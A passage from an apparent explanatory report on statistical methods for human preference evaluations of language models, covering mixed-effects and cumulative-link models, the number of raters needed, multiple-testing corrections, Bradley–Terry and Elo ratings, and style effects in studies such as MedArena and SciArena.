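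The researchers also compared the reviewers with a paired test on each paper's rates. For the gap in correctness between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human, this test gave p = 0.046 and the GLMM gave p < 0.001. They attribute the difference to the GLMM's greater power, since it uses every criticism instead of averaging by paper.

The GLMM may understate the uncertainty in the gap between GPT-5.2 and the human, because it doesn't allow that gap to vary between papers or between scientists. Its random intercept only allows the criticisms of some papers to be correct more often than those of others, whoever wrote them. The paired test uses the gap on each paper, so it accounts for variation between papers. To do the same, the GLMM would need a random slope, which is a separate reviewer effect for each paper. Side-by-side votes avoid the issue, because each vote is already a comparison and a random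 intercept for the rater covers differences in preference.

The standard errors also look too small. About a quarter of the variance in the model is between papers, which implies a standard deviation of 1.06 for the paper effects. With 82 papers, the standard error of b0 should be at least 1.06 / √82 = 0.12, but the reported figure is 0.057. The reported standard error for the gap between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human is 0.149, whereas an ordinary logistic regression that treated every judgment as independent would give 0.19. The likely cause is the fitting method, variational Bayes, which usually treats the uncertainty in each parameter as independent of the others. With a standard error of 0.19, p would still be below 0.001, so the missing random slope is the more serious problem.

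The model also includes no effect for the scientist. Only 27 of the 82 papers had a second scientist, so for the other 55 the effect of the paper can't be separated from the effect of the scientist who judged it. A scientist's strictness becomes part of the paper effect and cancels out when reviewers are compared, but a scientist's liking for the way AI reviews are written does not.

### Ties and graded votes

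A binomial model needs a yes or a no, so it has no place for ties or for the difference between "much better" and "somewhat better". A cumulative-link mixed model keeps these categories. It imagines that each rater has a strength of preference on a continuous scale and votes according to which cut-off points it falls between. With three options, the model has one cut-off between a loss and a tie and another between a tie and a win:

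logit P(loss) = −c − (b0 + uᵢ + vₐ)

logit P(loss or tie) = c − (b0 + uᵢ + vₐ)

Because the cut-offs are at equal distances from zero, b0 = 0 still means that a typical rater is as likely to prefer one system as the other. A larger c means that raters call ties more readily. In Feng and colleagues' comparison of OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy (45.0% wins, 14.7% losses and 40.3% ties), the log-odds of a loss are −1.76 and the log-odds of a loss or tie are 0.20, ignoring the random effects. Solving −c − b0 = −1.76 and c − b0 = 0.20 gives b0 = 0.78 and c = 0.98.

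*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this kind. The researchers paired a therapist's answer to each of 90 questions from a public counselling site with an answer by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. A group of 150 members of the public rated the answers one at a time on five-point scales. The researchers subtracted the therapist's score from the chatbot's and fitted a cumulative-link model to the differences, which ranged from −4 to 4, with eight cut-offs and a random intercept for each participant. Participants liked the chatbots' answers better than the therapists', but Gemini scored lower than ChatGPT. Gemini's coefficient was −1.16, which means its odds of a more favourable difference were about a third of ChatGPT's.

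That coefficient applies only to participants who had never had therapy. Among those with less than a year of therapy, the interaction term more than cancels it out. The model also has no random effect for the question, which is a clear case of Clark's problem. Each question had an answer from only one of the three chatbots, so Gemini and ChatGPT answered different sets of 30 questions and were compared with different therapists' answers. If the therapists' answers in Gemini's set happened to be better, Gemini's scores would have been lower for that reason alone. A random intercept for the question would have widened the interval to allow for this.

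Wang and colleagues also recruited 23 licensed therapists, who rated the answers on the same scales and on whether they were professionally acceptable. The researchers decided that 23 people were too few for their mixed model, which had many demographic predictors, so they compared the therapists' ratings using simple paired tests. Those tests can show that the therapists in the study rated the chatbots' answers higher, but they treat one therapist's ratings of several questions as independent and don't estimate how much therapists differ.

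## Two physicians with different preferences and the number of raters a study needs

Seven readers are few, but clinical studies often have fewer. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reviews studies of people reading scans with AI help. Each data set had 2 to 18 readers, with a median of 5.5. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) had two readers.

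Two versions of an open medical model were trained to plan fertility treatment, using 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu. The SFT version (supervised fine-tuning) learned to imitate worked examples. The GRPO version (group relative policy optimization) then had a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, such as the right procedure or drug dose. Two specialists in reproductive medicine, both co-authors of the paper, read three unlabelled plans in random order for each of 100 patients and picked the best. Two plans came from the models, and the third was the treating physician's, with an explanation that ChatGPT-4o had drafted and specialists had edited.

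A specialist who found two plans equally good gave half a pick to each. Of the 200 picks, SFT received 102.3, GRPO 52.4 and the physician's plan 45.3.

Liu and colleagues compared the two models by leaving out the picks for the physician's plan. SFT won 102.3 of the remaining 154.7 picks, which they report as 66.2%. This isn't quite a head-to-head win rate, because specialists who picked the physician's plan didn't record which model came second. SFT's win rate would have been 51% if all 45.3 of those picks had gone to GRPO instead, and 74% if they had all gone to SFT.

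### One win rate, two p-values

SFT's lead over GRPO has an adjusted P value below .001. The main text specifies the tests used for the specialists' ratings and the automatic accuracy scores, but not the one used for the win rates. The 95% intervals suggest that this test treated the picks as independent. The interval for SFT's share of the three-way picks, 44.2% to 58.1%, is exactly what the standard formula for a proportion gives for 200 independent picks. Under the same assumption, SFT's 66.2% of 154.7 picks against GRPO is four standard errors above 50%, which gives a P value below .001.

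But one specialist preferred SFT to GRPO 77.5% of the time and the other 54%. Treating these two people as a sample of specialists gives a different result:

1. The average of the two win rates is 65.75%, which is 15.75 points above 50%.
2. Their standard deviation is 16.6 points. Dividing by √2, for two raters, gives a standard error of 11.75 points.
3. The t statistic is 15.75 / 11.75 = 1.34. Two raters leave one degree of freedom, so p is about 0.41.

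Both p-values can be right because they apply to different groups of raters. The small one applies only to these two specialists, who would very probably favour SFT again on average if they judged another 100 patients. The large one applies to specialists in general, and two of them give almost no information about how a third would vote.

The second test also has very little power. With one degree of freedom, the average has to be 12.7 standard errors from 50% to be significant at the 5% level. An average of 65.75% would be significant only if the two win rates were within 2.5 points of each other. Each specialist made only about 75 to 80 picks between the two models, so even two specialists with identical preferences would usually differ by more than that by chance. A p-value of 0.41 is therefore not evidence that specialists are indifferent between the models.

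The gap between the two specialists is probably real, however. It is 23.5 points, about three times what chance would typically produce.

### What a study with very few raters can report

Radiology researchers have long dealt with this problem because several doctors often read the same scans. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* distinguishes three analyses, which match the bootstraps that resample raters, questions or both. The paper recommends at least four readers, preferably more, if the result should hold for new readers as well as new cases. With fewer, it recommends treating the readers as fixed.

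Under that advice, Liu and colleagues' main result would be two win rates. Approximate intervals, assuming that each specialist's picks are independent, are:

| | SFT preferred to GRPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 77.5% | 67% to 85% |
| Second specialist | 54% | 43% to 65% |

The first specialist clearly preferred SFT and the second had no clear preference, so the pooled rate of 66.2% describes neither of them. Liu and colleagues give both rates, warn about the variability between raters and call their clinical findings exploratory, but their abstract reports only the pooled picks.

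*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes the same point about panels of model judges. If a study treats its three models as the only ones of interest, its reliability figures are higher, but they describe only that panel's judgments. The paper recommends that researchers state whether their claims are about the panel they used or about model judges more generally.

With slightly larger panels, the choice between fixed and random readers can determine whether a result is significant. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five observers rated scan quality. The researchers treated readers as fixed because they thought five were too few for a random-reader analysis, but they also ran the random-reader analysis as a check. It gave wider intervals, and one of the new methods no longer had a significant advantage on two of the image-quality questions.

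There is no agreed minimum number of raters for treating them as random. *Fixed or random?* lists rules of thumb of five to eight groups in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, and finds no systematic analysis behind any of them. In the simulations in Gomes (2022), *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, having few groups made the variance between groups hard to estimate but had little influence on the estimates of the fixed effects or their uncertainty. This result probably doesn't carry over to side-by-side votes, because the fixed effect there is b0, the typical rater's preference, and its uncertainty depends directly on how much raters differ.

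### Ten psychiatrists and a binomial test

A larger panel doesn't help if the analysis ignores who cast each vote. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026) describe MIND, a system they built to answer questions about the antidepressant escitalopram from patient-education material. They prepared 50 questions, and MIND declined to answer 12. For the other 38, ten psychiatrists compared MIND's answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which system wrote which.

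The psychiatrists chose ChatGPT in 57.6% of the 380 votes. A binomial test, which treats every vote as an independent coin toss, gave p = 0.003.

Hish and colleagues write that most psychiatrists preferred ChatGPT, but 57.6% is a share of votes. The breakdown by experience looks different:

| Psychiatrists | Number | Votes | ChatGPT preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early career | 4 | 152 | 71.7% |
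| Middle career | 4 | 152 | 49.3% |
| Late career | 2 | 76 | 46.1% |

ChatGPT's whole lead came from the four early-career psychiatrists. The other six chose it in 110 of their 228 votes, or 48%.

These figures also put a lower limit on the p-value from a test that treats each psychiatrist as one observation. If everyone in a group had exactly the group's win rate, the ten win rates would have a standard deviation of 12.2 points and a standard error of 3.9 points, so t would be 7.6 / 3.9 = 1.98 on nine degrees of freedom, and p would be 0.08. Any difference within a group increases the standard deviation and p. Chance variation in 38 votes per person would alone raise p to about 0.12.

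The difference between career groups may be real. Hish and colleagues suggest that younger doctors are more used to ChatGPT's style, or that older ones prefer more detail (ChatGPT's answers averaged 45 words and MIND's 84). But with groups of four, four and two, one or two unusual people could produce the same pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few psychiatrists to tell whether the difference is real.

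### A planning rule

Researchers can work out how many raters they need before they recruit anyone. The mixed-effects model for the short stories gives a simple formula, provided that every rater votes on every question. With Q questions and R raters, an estimate of b0 has three sources of error:

- **Questions.** The questions in the study may happen to suit the system. If question effects have variance σ²Q, the average of Q of them has variance σ²Q / Q.
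- **Raters.** The raters may happen to like the system more than others would. The average of R rater effects has variance σ²R / R.
- **Single votes.** Each vote is partly a matter of chance, so a win rate of p from QR votes has variance p(1 − p) / QR. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1 / [p(1 − p)] times as much. Multiplying the variance by the square of that factor gives 1 / [QRp(1 − p)].

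Adding the three gives:

variance of b0 ≈ σ²Q / Q + σ²R / R + 1 / [QRp(1 − p)]

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports a variance of zero between story pairs and 0.49 between readers for overall preference between GPT-5 (auto) and GPT-4o. With 20 pairs, seven readers and a 60% win rate, the reader term is 0.070 and the vote term is 0.030, as in the earlier hand calculation, so readers account for 70% of the sum. The table shows the effect of doubling the number of votes in each of two ways.

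| Design | Votes | Reader term | Vote term | Standard error of b0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, 7 readers | 140 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.32 |
| 40 questions, 7 readers | 280 | 0.070 | 0.015 | 0.29 |
| 20 questions, 14 readers | 280 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.22 |

Doubling the number of questions barely reduces the standard error, because the part due to differences between readers stays the same. Even with unlimited questions, seven readers would give a standard error of 0.26.

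The psychologist Jacob Westfall and colleagues stated the general principle that researchers should gain power by adding to whichever group contributes the most variation. *Age-Related Differences in Naming Latency Variability* applies it to an experiment on how quickly younger and older adults name things. Participants varied more than items did, and in simulations adding participants raised power more than adding items did. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* explains how to use Westfall's online calculator. The user enters an effect size and the share of the total variance that comes from participants, items and other sources, usually estimated from an earlier study.

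### From standard error to number of raters

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, 80% power requires b0 to be 2.80 standard errors from zero. The threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors, and the additional 0.84 puts 80% of estimates beyond it.

A 60% win rate has log-odds of 0.405. Because readers differ, the typical reader's preference is slightly stronger than the average, which puts b0 at about 0.44. The standard error must therefore be at most 0.44 / 2.80 = 0.157, which is a variance of 0.0247. With 60 questions, the formula gives:

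(0.49 + 1 / (60 × 0.24)) / R = 0.559 / R

Setting this equal to 0.0247 gives R = 22.7, so the study needs 23 readers. Using 0.405 for b0 instead would give 27. The design with seven readers and 20 story pairs had only about a 28% chance of detecting a preference of this size.

The number of raters a study needs also depends on how much the questions differ. The table compares a question variance of zero with a variance of 0.28, the median in the story study.

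| Questions | Readers needed, question variance 0 | Readers needed, question variance 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 | 66 |
| 40 | 25 | 34 |
| 60 | 23 | 28 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 20 |

If the question variance is 0.28, no number of readers would be enough for a study with fewer than 12 questions. The estimate of zero for this variance is very uncertain, so 60 questions is a much safer choice than 20, although it reduces the number of readers needed by only six if the variance is in fact zero.

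The number of readers needed depends even more on the size of the preference. With 60 questions and no question variance, detecting a 70% win rate takes about six readers, and detecting 55% takes about 93. Researchers should therefore plan for the smallest preference that would matter to them. A win rate from an earlier small study is a poor basis for planning because it may be too high by chance.

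According to the power calculation in the story study's appendix, the smallest effect the study could detect with 80% power was about 13 points for one matchup. That calculation allows only for clustering by story pair. Including the variance between readers raises the figure to about 20 points. None of the three overall preferences was nearly that large.

### How far to trust the answer

The formula uses a normal approximation, which underestimates the number of readers needed when the panel is small. Allowing for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from 23 readers would add about two more. For the 70% win rate, six readers is certainly too few. The formula also applies the same p(1 − p) to every vote, although readers who strongly prefer one system vote more consistently than readers who don't.

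A bigger problem is that the variance of 0.49 comes from only seven readers. Even if their effects could be measured without error, a 95% interval for the variance would run from about 0.2 to 2.4. Across that range, a study with an average win rate of 60% would need between about a dozen and more than 60 readers. Researchers could recruit in two stages and re-estimate the variance after the first, if they fix the stopping rule in advance. For sparse designs such as Real-POCQi, where most physicians see only a few questions, the vote term should use the actual number of votes instead of Q × R. The other two terms also become larger if the votes are spread unevenly across raters or questions.

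Many studies leave out the rater term. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) describes the development of a benchmark for AI in language teaching. In its power analysis, 38 items per skill are enough to distinguish a 70% preference from 50%. That calculation treats the items as independent. If three raters voted on all 38 items and differed as much as the story readers did, the chance of detecting the preference would be about 50%. In the same analysis, the separate mixed-effects comparison of different skills has a power of only about 45%.

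Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real data to test how significance tests change when they ignore that the same people rated many conversations. The data were safety ratings of 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. In simulations, they compared an artificial model that matched the human ratings with one that they had made slightly worse. With 5,000 ratings, a pigeonhole bootstrap, which resamples both conversations and raters, gave a p-value of 0.045 for the difference in accuracy. Drawing raters separately for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one, gave a p-value of 0.019.

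In a larger set of social media comments, the same raters judged each batch of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset creators seriously consider using more raters per item. Their simulations compare models with a human standard, so the numbers don't apply to side-by-side votes, but those votes are open to the same error.

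### Several outcomes and the Holm correction

Most side-by-side studies run more than one test, and each adds a chance of a false positive. If the story study's 18 tests were independent and no reader preferred any model, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or below. The researcher sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. No adjusted value may be smaller than the one before it. Liu and colleagues used it for the scores, from 1 to 5, that their two specialists gave each model's plans:

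| Score | P value | Multiplied by | Holm-adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment feasibility | .02 | 3 | .06 |
| Clinical reasoning | .03 | 2 | .07 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | .21 | 1 | .21 |

SFT had the higher average on all three, but none of the differences was significant after correction. The published adjusted values were calculated from unrounded p-values.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025), reported the same average scores but found significant differences in feasibility and reasoning (adjusted p = 0.045 and 0.048). It used paired t-tests and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results and is less strict than Holm. The journal version replaced the t-tests with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which use the ranks of the differences.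 Applying Holm to the original t-tests would have left feasibility at 0.045 and raised reasoning to 0.066. The stricter correction alone was therefore enough to change the conclusion on reasoning, while the conclusion on feasibility changed because of the new test. Because both sets of choices are defensible, it is better to choose the test and correction before seeing the data.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also weakened the other half of the paper's argument, that GRPO was more accurate on automatic measures even though specialists liked it less. Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of decision, and GRPO beat SFT on only one, the choice of fertility procedure, by 2.7 points. The p-value for that difference was 0.020 before correction and 0.118 after Holm correction across nine comparisons.

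In the story study, the strictest Holm threshold would be 0.05 / 18 = 0.0028. Approximate p-values calculated from the published intervals suggest that at most one of the five significant preferences would remain significant, and that one, GPT-5 (auto) on emotion provocation, is borderline.

A better approach is to name one primary outcome in advance, such as overall preference between two particular systems, and test it at the full 5% level. The other outcomes can then be reported with their intervals as exploratory results. Feng and colleagues fixed their main measure before they had data, but they still tested it for four systems on five criteria. If three comparisons matter equally, the researchers should plan for enough readers to allow for the correction for multiple tests. With 60 questions, detecting a 60% win rate takes 23 readers without correction, about 31 when the result has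 to pass the strictest of three Holm thresholds, and about 43 with 18 tests.

Holm's method assumes that each p-value was correct before adjustment. Hish and colleagues ran four main tests on the psychiatrists' votes and ratings, and Holm's method would raise the p-value for overall preference only from 0.003 to 0.009. Treating the ten psychiatrists as the sample raises it to at least 0.08.

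## Clinicians and scientists who vote on their own questions

In most side-by-side studies, researchers choose the questions and then recruit people to judge the answers. On MedArena, a website open only to clinicians, the raters ask their own questions and vote on answers from two randomly chosen models.

### Who voted, what they asked and why

By November 1, 2025, Wu and colleagues had collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians on answers by 12 models. American clinicians sign in with their national provider number or through the professional network Doximity, which employs one of the paper's authors. Clinicians elsewhere give credentials that nobody verifies. Among users who stated a qualification, 84% were physicians, and 62% of users had at least five years of licensed practice. All the models were general-purpose, because DoxGPT and OpenEvidence offered no programming interface that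 the site could use.

About a third of the questions concerned treatment and guidelines, and about a third concerned medical facts. A fifth were diagnostic cases, and the rest included letters to patients, insurance appeals and templates for notes. In about 20% of the conversations, the clinician asked follow-up questions before voting, so those votes cover the whole exchange.

Only 153 votes (9.7%) came with a written reason. A language model sorted these reasons into categories, and about a third concerned depth and detail, while about a fifth concerned accuracy. Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that clinicians mentioned both depth and clarity more often than accuracy, but their detailed results rank accuracy second, ahead of clarity. The reasons also varied by task, with clarity making up 60% for questions about communicating with patients and depth 75% for documentation, although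 these shares rest on few comments.

Clinicians may care about accuracy even if they rarely give it as the reason for their choice, because it can't be the reason when both answers look correct.

### What one vote per question costs and buys

Each pair of answers in MedArena gets only one vote, so researchers can't compute Fleiss' kappa or spot a vote that most colleagues would reject. They also can't separate the effects of rater and question. If a neurologist keeps voting for one model, the neurologist may like its style or the model may be good at neurology.

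The asker may also be a poor judge of the answer, because people often ask about things they don't know. A clinician who doesn't know the right dose can't tell which of two confidently worded answers gives the wrong one.

The 1,571 votes cover nearly as many questions, all of which clinicians wanted to ask, and each rater knew exactly what the question meant and what would have helped. The votes are still clustered by rater, because some clinicians voted many times and most voted only a few times. Wu and colleagues give bootstrap intervals but don't say whether they resampled votes or clinicians.

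### The Bradley–Terry model

Twelve models make 66 possible pairings, which leaves an average of 24 votes for each. That is too few to compare most models directly, and a plain win rate depends on which opponents a model happened to meet. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, solves both problems by giving every system one score:

logit P(system i beats system j) = βᵢ − βⱼ

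Suppose that raters compare systems A, B and C, and that A and B meet far more often than the other pairs.

| Pair | Votes | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80–20 | 80% | 78.5% |
| B against C | 20–10 | 67% | 61.5% |
| A against C | 7–3 | 70% | 85.4% |

B beat C two to one in direct comparisons, but C had the higher overall win rate. C won 13 of its 40 votes (33%) and B won 40 of its 130 (31%). B's rate is lower because 100 of its votes were against A, the strongest system.

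The software fits the model as a logistic regression with one row per vote, one column per system and no intercept. A vote on A against C has +1 in A's column, −1 in C's and 0 in B's, and the outcome is 1 if A won. Only differences between scores matter, so one score has to be fixed. With B's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are 1.29 for A and −0.47 for C. These scores make each system's expected number of wins equal its actual number. For A, that is 100 × 0.785 against B plus 10 × 0.854 against C, or 87 wins.

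The fitted model gives A an 85% chance of beating C, although A won only seven of their ten votes. The 130 votes that involve B are strong indirect evidence, and the ten direct votes change the estimate only a little. If the 85% is right, A would win seven or fewer of ten votes by chance about one time in six. The model's weakness is that it assumes a single scale, so the fitted scores would not show any special strength C had against A.

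Leaderboards usually multiply the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and centre them on 1,000, so a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. Here this gives 1,177 for A, 952 for B and 871 for C. The centre is arbitrary. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o ranked highest on MedArena, though newer models have since replaced all three. In the published table, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking has 1,128 points and GPT-4o has 1,103. On the usual scale, a 25-point gap means the higher-rated model wins 54% of the time. Only one of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the table has a p-value below 0.05.

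### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve but update after every vote. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the current ratings, system i's expected score is:

Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

After the vote, model i's rating changes by K × (S − Eᵢ), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and Eᵢ is the model's expected score. The constant K sets how fast ratings move.

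The order of the votes affects Elo ratings. Suppose two systems start at 1,000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. The system that wins first ends at 998.5, and its rival ends at 1,001.5. This suits chess, where recent games are better evidence of a player's current strength. A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve, so the order shouldn't matter.

MedArena's Elo ratings use K = 4, so the order of the votes hardly matters, but ratings stay close to their starting point of 1,000 for a long time. Against opponents with steady ratings, a system needs about 120 votes to move halfway to its proper rating. Gemini 1.5 Flash had too few votes for that. Its Elo rating was 979, with an interval of 961 to 994, while its Bradley–Terry rating was 810, with an interval of 576 to 951. The Elo interval is narrow only because the rating had hardly moved. For the models with more votes, the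 two methods agree closely.

### Davidson's model for ties

Like other binomial models, the Bradley–Terry model leaves out ties, which are common. In Chatbot Arena's data up to September 2024, 20.4% of 1.37 million votes were ties, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Roger Davidson extended the model in 1970. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, write it in terms of strengths, where a system's strength α is e raised to its score. The three outcomes have probabilities in these proportions:

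i wins : j wins : tie = αᵢ : αⱼ : δ√(αᵢαⱼ)

The parameter δ sets how common ties are. Between two equal systems, the chance of a tie is δ/(2 + δ).

In the earlier example, system X had 45 wins, 30 losses and 25 ties against system Y. The ratio of strengths is 45/30 = 1.5, and δ is 25/√(45 × 30) = 0.68. Ties become rarer as the difference in strength grows. With this δ, two equal systems would tie 25.4% of the time. If X met a system with a quarter of its strength, wins, losses and ties would be in the proportions 4 : 1 : 1.36, or 63%, 16% and 21%.

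Counting each tie as half a win would give odds of 57.5 to 42.5, or 1.35 instead of 1.5, which makes the systems look closer together but usually doesn't change their ranking. Firth and colleagues note that when every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model gives exactly the same ranking as counting wins plus half the ties. Without its random effects, the cumulative-link model used earlier for OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 is another model that allows for ties, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967.

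### Adding style to the regression

Feng and colleagues checked for a length effect by splitting their votes according to which answer was longer. A regression can handle several features of style together:

logit P(A preferred) = β_A − β_B + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in bold text) + …

Wu and colleagues added five such terms. For each feature except citations, which an answer either had or lacked, they divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. They then standardised the result, so a coefficient is the change in log-odds when this relative difference grows by one standard deviation. The last column of the table gives the corresponding chance of winning for an answer that would otherwise win half the time.

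| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 | 65% |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 | 40% |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 | 53% |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 | 53% |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 | 52% |

Clinicians favoured answers with more bold text and fewer lists. They also tended to pick the longer answer, with a median of 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for rejected ones. Length was not significant after the regression adjusted for the model and the other features, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it contributes little. The interval is too wide to support that conclusion, because its upper end corresponds to a 58% chance that clinicians prefer the longer answer.

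They also report that ratings with and without the style terms correlate at 0.96, and conclude that the rankings are stable. Yet with the style terms included, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points. Style accounts for a fair part of the gap between those two models, which shrank from 257 points to 161. That lowers Gemini's expected win rate against Claude from 81% to 72%.

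### Scientists and citations

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar site for scientific questions. A user asks about the research literature, and two models write answers with citations, using the same retrieved passages. The software strips bold text and other formatting. The 20,832 votes came mainly from 102 graduate students, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training.

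SciArena also measured rater agreement, which a single vote per question cannot do. For 400 pairs of answers, a second researcher from a similar field also voted. The two agreed 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76, far above the near-zero values for the psychotherapy clinicians and the story readers. When raters judged the same pair again at least two weeks later, they repeated their own vote 94% of the time.

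*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) used 12,249 of these votes to study which features of an answer are associated with winning. It also used 169 votes from the benchmark *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), where 31 raters, nearly all PhD students, compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These raters did not vote on their own questions, because a language model had extracted the questions from survey articles.

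The model for the SciArena votes, in the notation of the lme4 software, is:

vote ~ diversity + count + age + length + content + (1 | model A) + (1 | model B) + (1 | model B : question type) + (1 | model A : field) + (1 | model B : field) + random slopes

- **vote** is 1 if the rater preferred answer A. Hou and colleagues left out ties and pairs that the rater called bad.
- **diversity, count, age, length and content** are fixed effects. Each is the difference between A and B, in standard deviations. Diversity measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources, count is the number of citations, and age is how old they are. Content is the share of an answer's meaning that its rival lacks, as a language model measures it.
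- **(1 | model A) and (1 | model B)** are random intercepts for the models that wrote the two answers. They do the job of the Bradley–Terry scores, and the ranking they produce has a correlation of 0.92 with SciArena's own leaderboard.
- **The terms with a colon** let a model be better or worse at certain kinds of question or in certain fields.
- **The random slopes** let the effect of a feature vary. For example, length may matter more in history than in physics, or more for one pair of models than for another.

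The formula has no term for the rater. An intercept for each rater would add little, because the answers appear in random order and the intercept would only capture a habit of picking the left or the right. A random slope for each rater would be more useful, since some researchers may like long answers and others dislike them. Without it, the intervals are probably too narrow.

The table gives the change in the chance of winning, in percentage points, when a difference grows by one standard deviation.

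| Feature | SciArena, 12,249 votes | ResearchQA, 169 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Citation count | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| Citation age | +0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) | – |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | – | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Unique content | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

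Raters in both studies preferred answers with more diverse citations but fewer citations overall. If one answer cites four papers once each and another cites the same four papers three times each, their diversity is equal, but the second has three times as many citations. Because the statistical model holds diversity constant, the negative effect of citation count largely reflects raters' dislike of repeated citations.

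Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite sign in their own votes. In their Bradley–Terry regression, citation count had a small positive coefficient of 0.039, and length had one of 0.141, which is worth about 3.5 points. The signs probably differ because longer answers contain more citations, sources and content, so the coefficient for length or any of these depends on which of the others the regression holds constant.

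The length effect in ResearchQA is less trustworthy. All 169 votes compare the same two models, and the regression has no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model wrote longer answers and was also better for other reasons, that advantage would appear as an effect of length.

### Bias or benefit

Lawyers and physicians preferred longer answers, which could have been a bias or a sensible response to the extra content. The same doubt applies to bold text and citations.

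Some of the evidence points to bias. Bold text adds no medical information, yet it had the largest coefficient on MedArena. One clinician explained a vote with "Essentially a tie, but clearer formatting." The median clinician spent 55 seconds on a pair of answers totaling roughly 1,400 words, which would mean reading nearly 1,500 words a minute. Many must have skimmed, and skimmers see headings and bold phrases. Citations can also sway the general public. On Search Arena, a similar site open to anyone, Zhao and colleagues note that irrelevant citations won almost as many votes as relevant ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29.

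The researchers on SciArena were more discerning. Zhao and colleagues had a language model check the citations in 3,000 votes. Citations that supported the text had a coefficient of +0.155, and citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the text had a coefficient of −0.154. The ResearchQA raters also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, but the four model judges that Hou and colleagues tested showed no clear sign of doing so.

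Longer answers can also contain more substance. Yifei and colleagues scored answers against checklists drawn from survey articles, and experts thought 87% of the items deserved at least a sentence. When the researchers removed a 250-word guideline, one research system's answers grew from 267 to 1,431 words and their coverage rose from 76% to 85%. But coverage measures only what an answer includes, and doesn't account for the time a busy clinician loses to padding.

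The SciArena result fits the more favourable reading. Once the regression controlled for unique content, length no longer helped an answer win, which suggests that researchers rewarded what the extra words contained. Three of the four model judges, voting on the same pairs, still favoured the longer answer by 9 to 11 points. The data don't show why clinicians preferred bold text. It may help someone find the dose in an emergency, or it may make a weak answer look organised.

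As Hou and colleagues stress, all these coefficients are correlations. An experiment would change one feature and keep the rest the same, for instance by showing half the clinicians an answer with its bold text removed. They did this for citations by scrambling titles and dates in the reference lists, but showed the altered versions only to the model judges.

### Preferred but wrong

The winning answer can be wrong even without any style effect. One MedArena user uploaded a microscope image of brain tissue and rejected both answers. Model A had named the wrong disease, and model B had mistaken the tissue for liver. MedArena's "neither" button keeps such a pair from counting as a win for either model, but only if the rater knows the answer, as this one evidently did. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that clinicians may prefer incorrect but persuasive answers.

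The share of winning answers on MedArena that are wrong is therefore unknown. To find it, specialists would have to check a sample of winners for errors without seeing the losing answers. SciArena had a more limited check, in which three of its authors examined 150 votes from the wider research community. They judged 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong, and didn't know the subject well enough to judge the other 17.

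## Professionals in 44 occupations compare model work with human work

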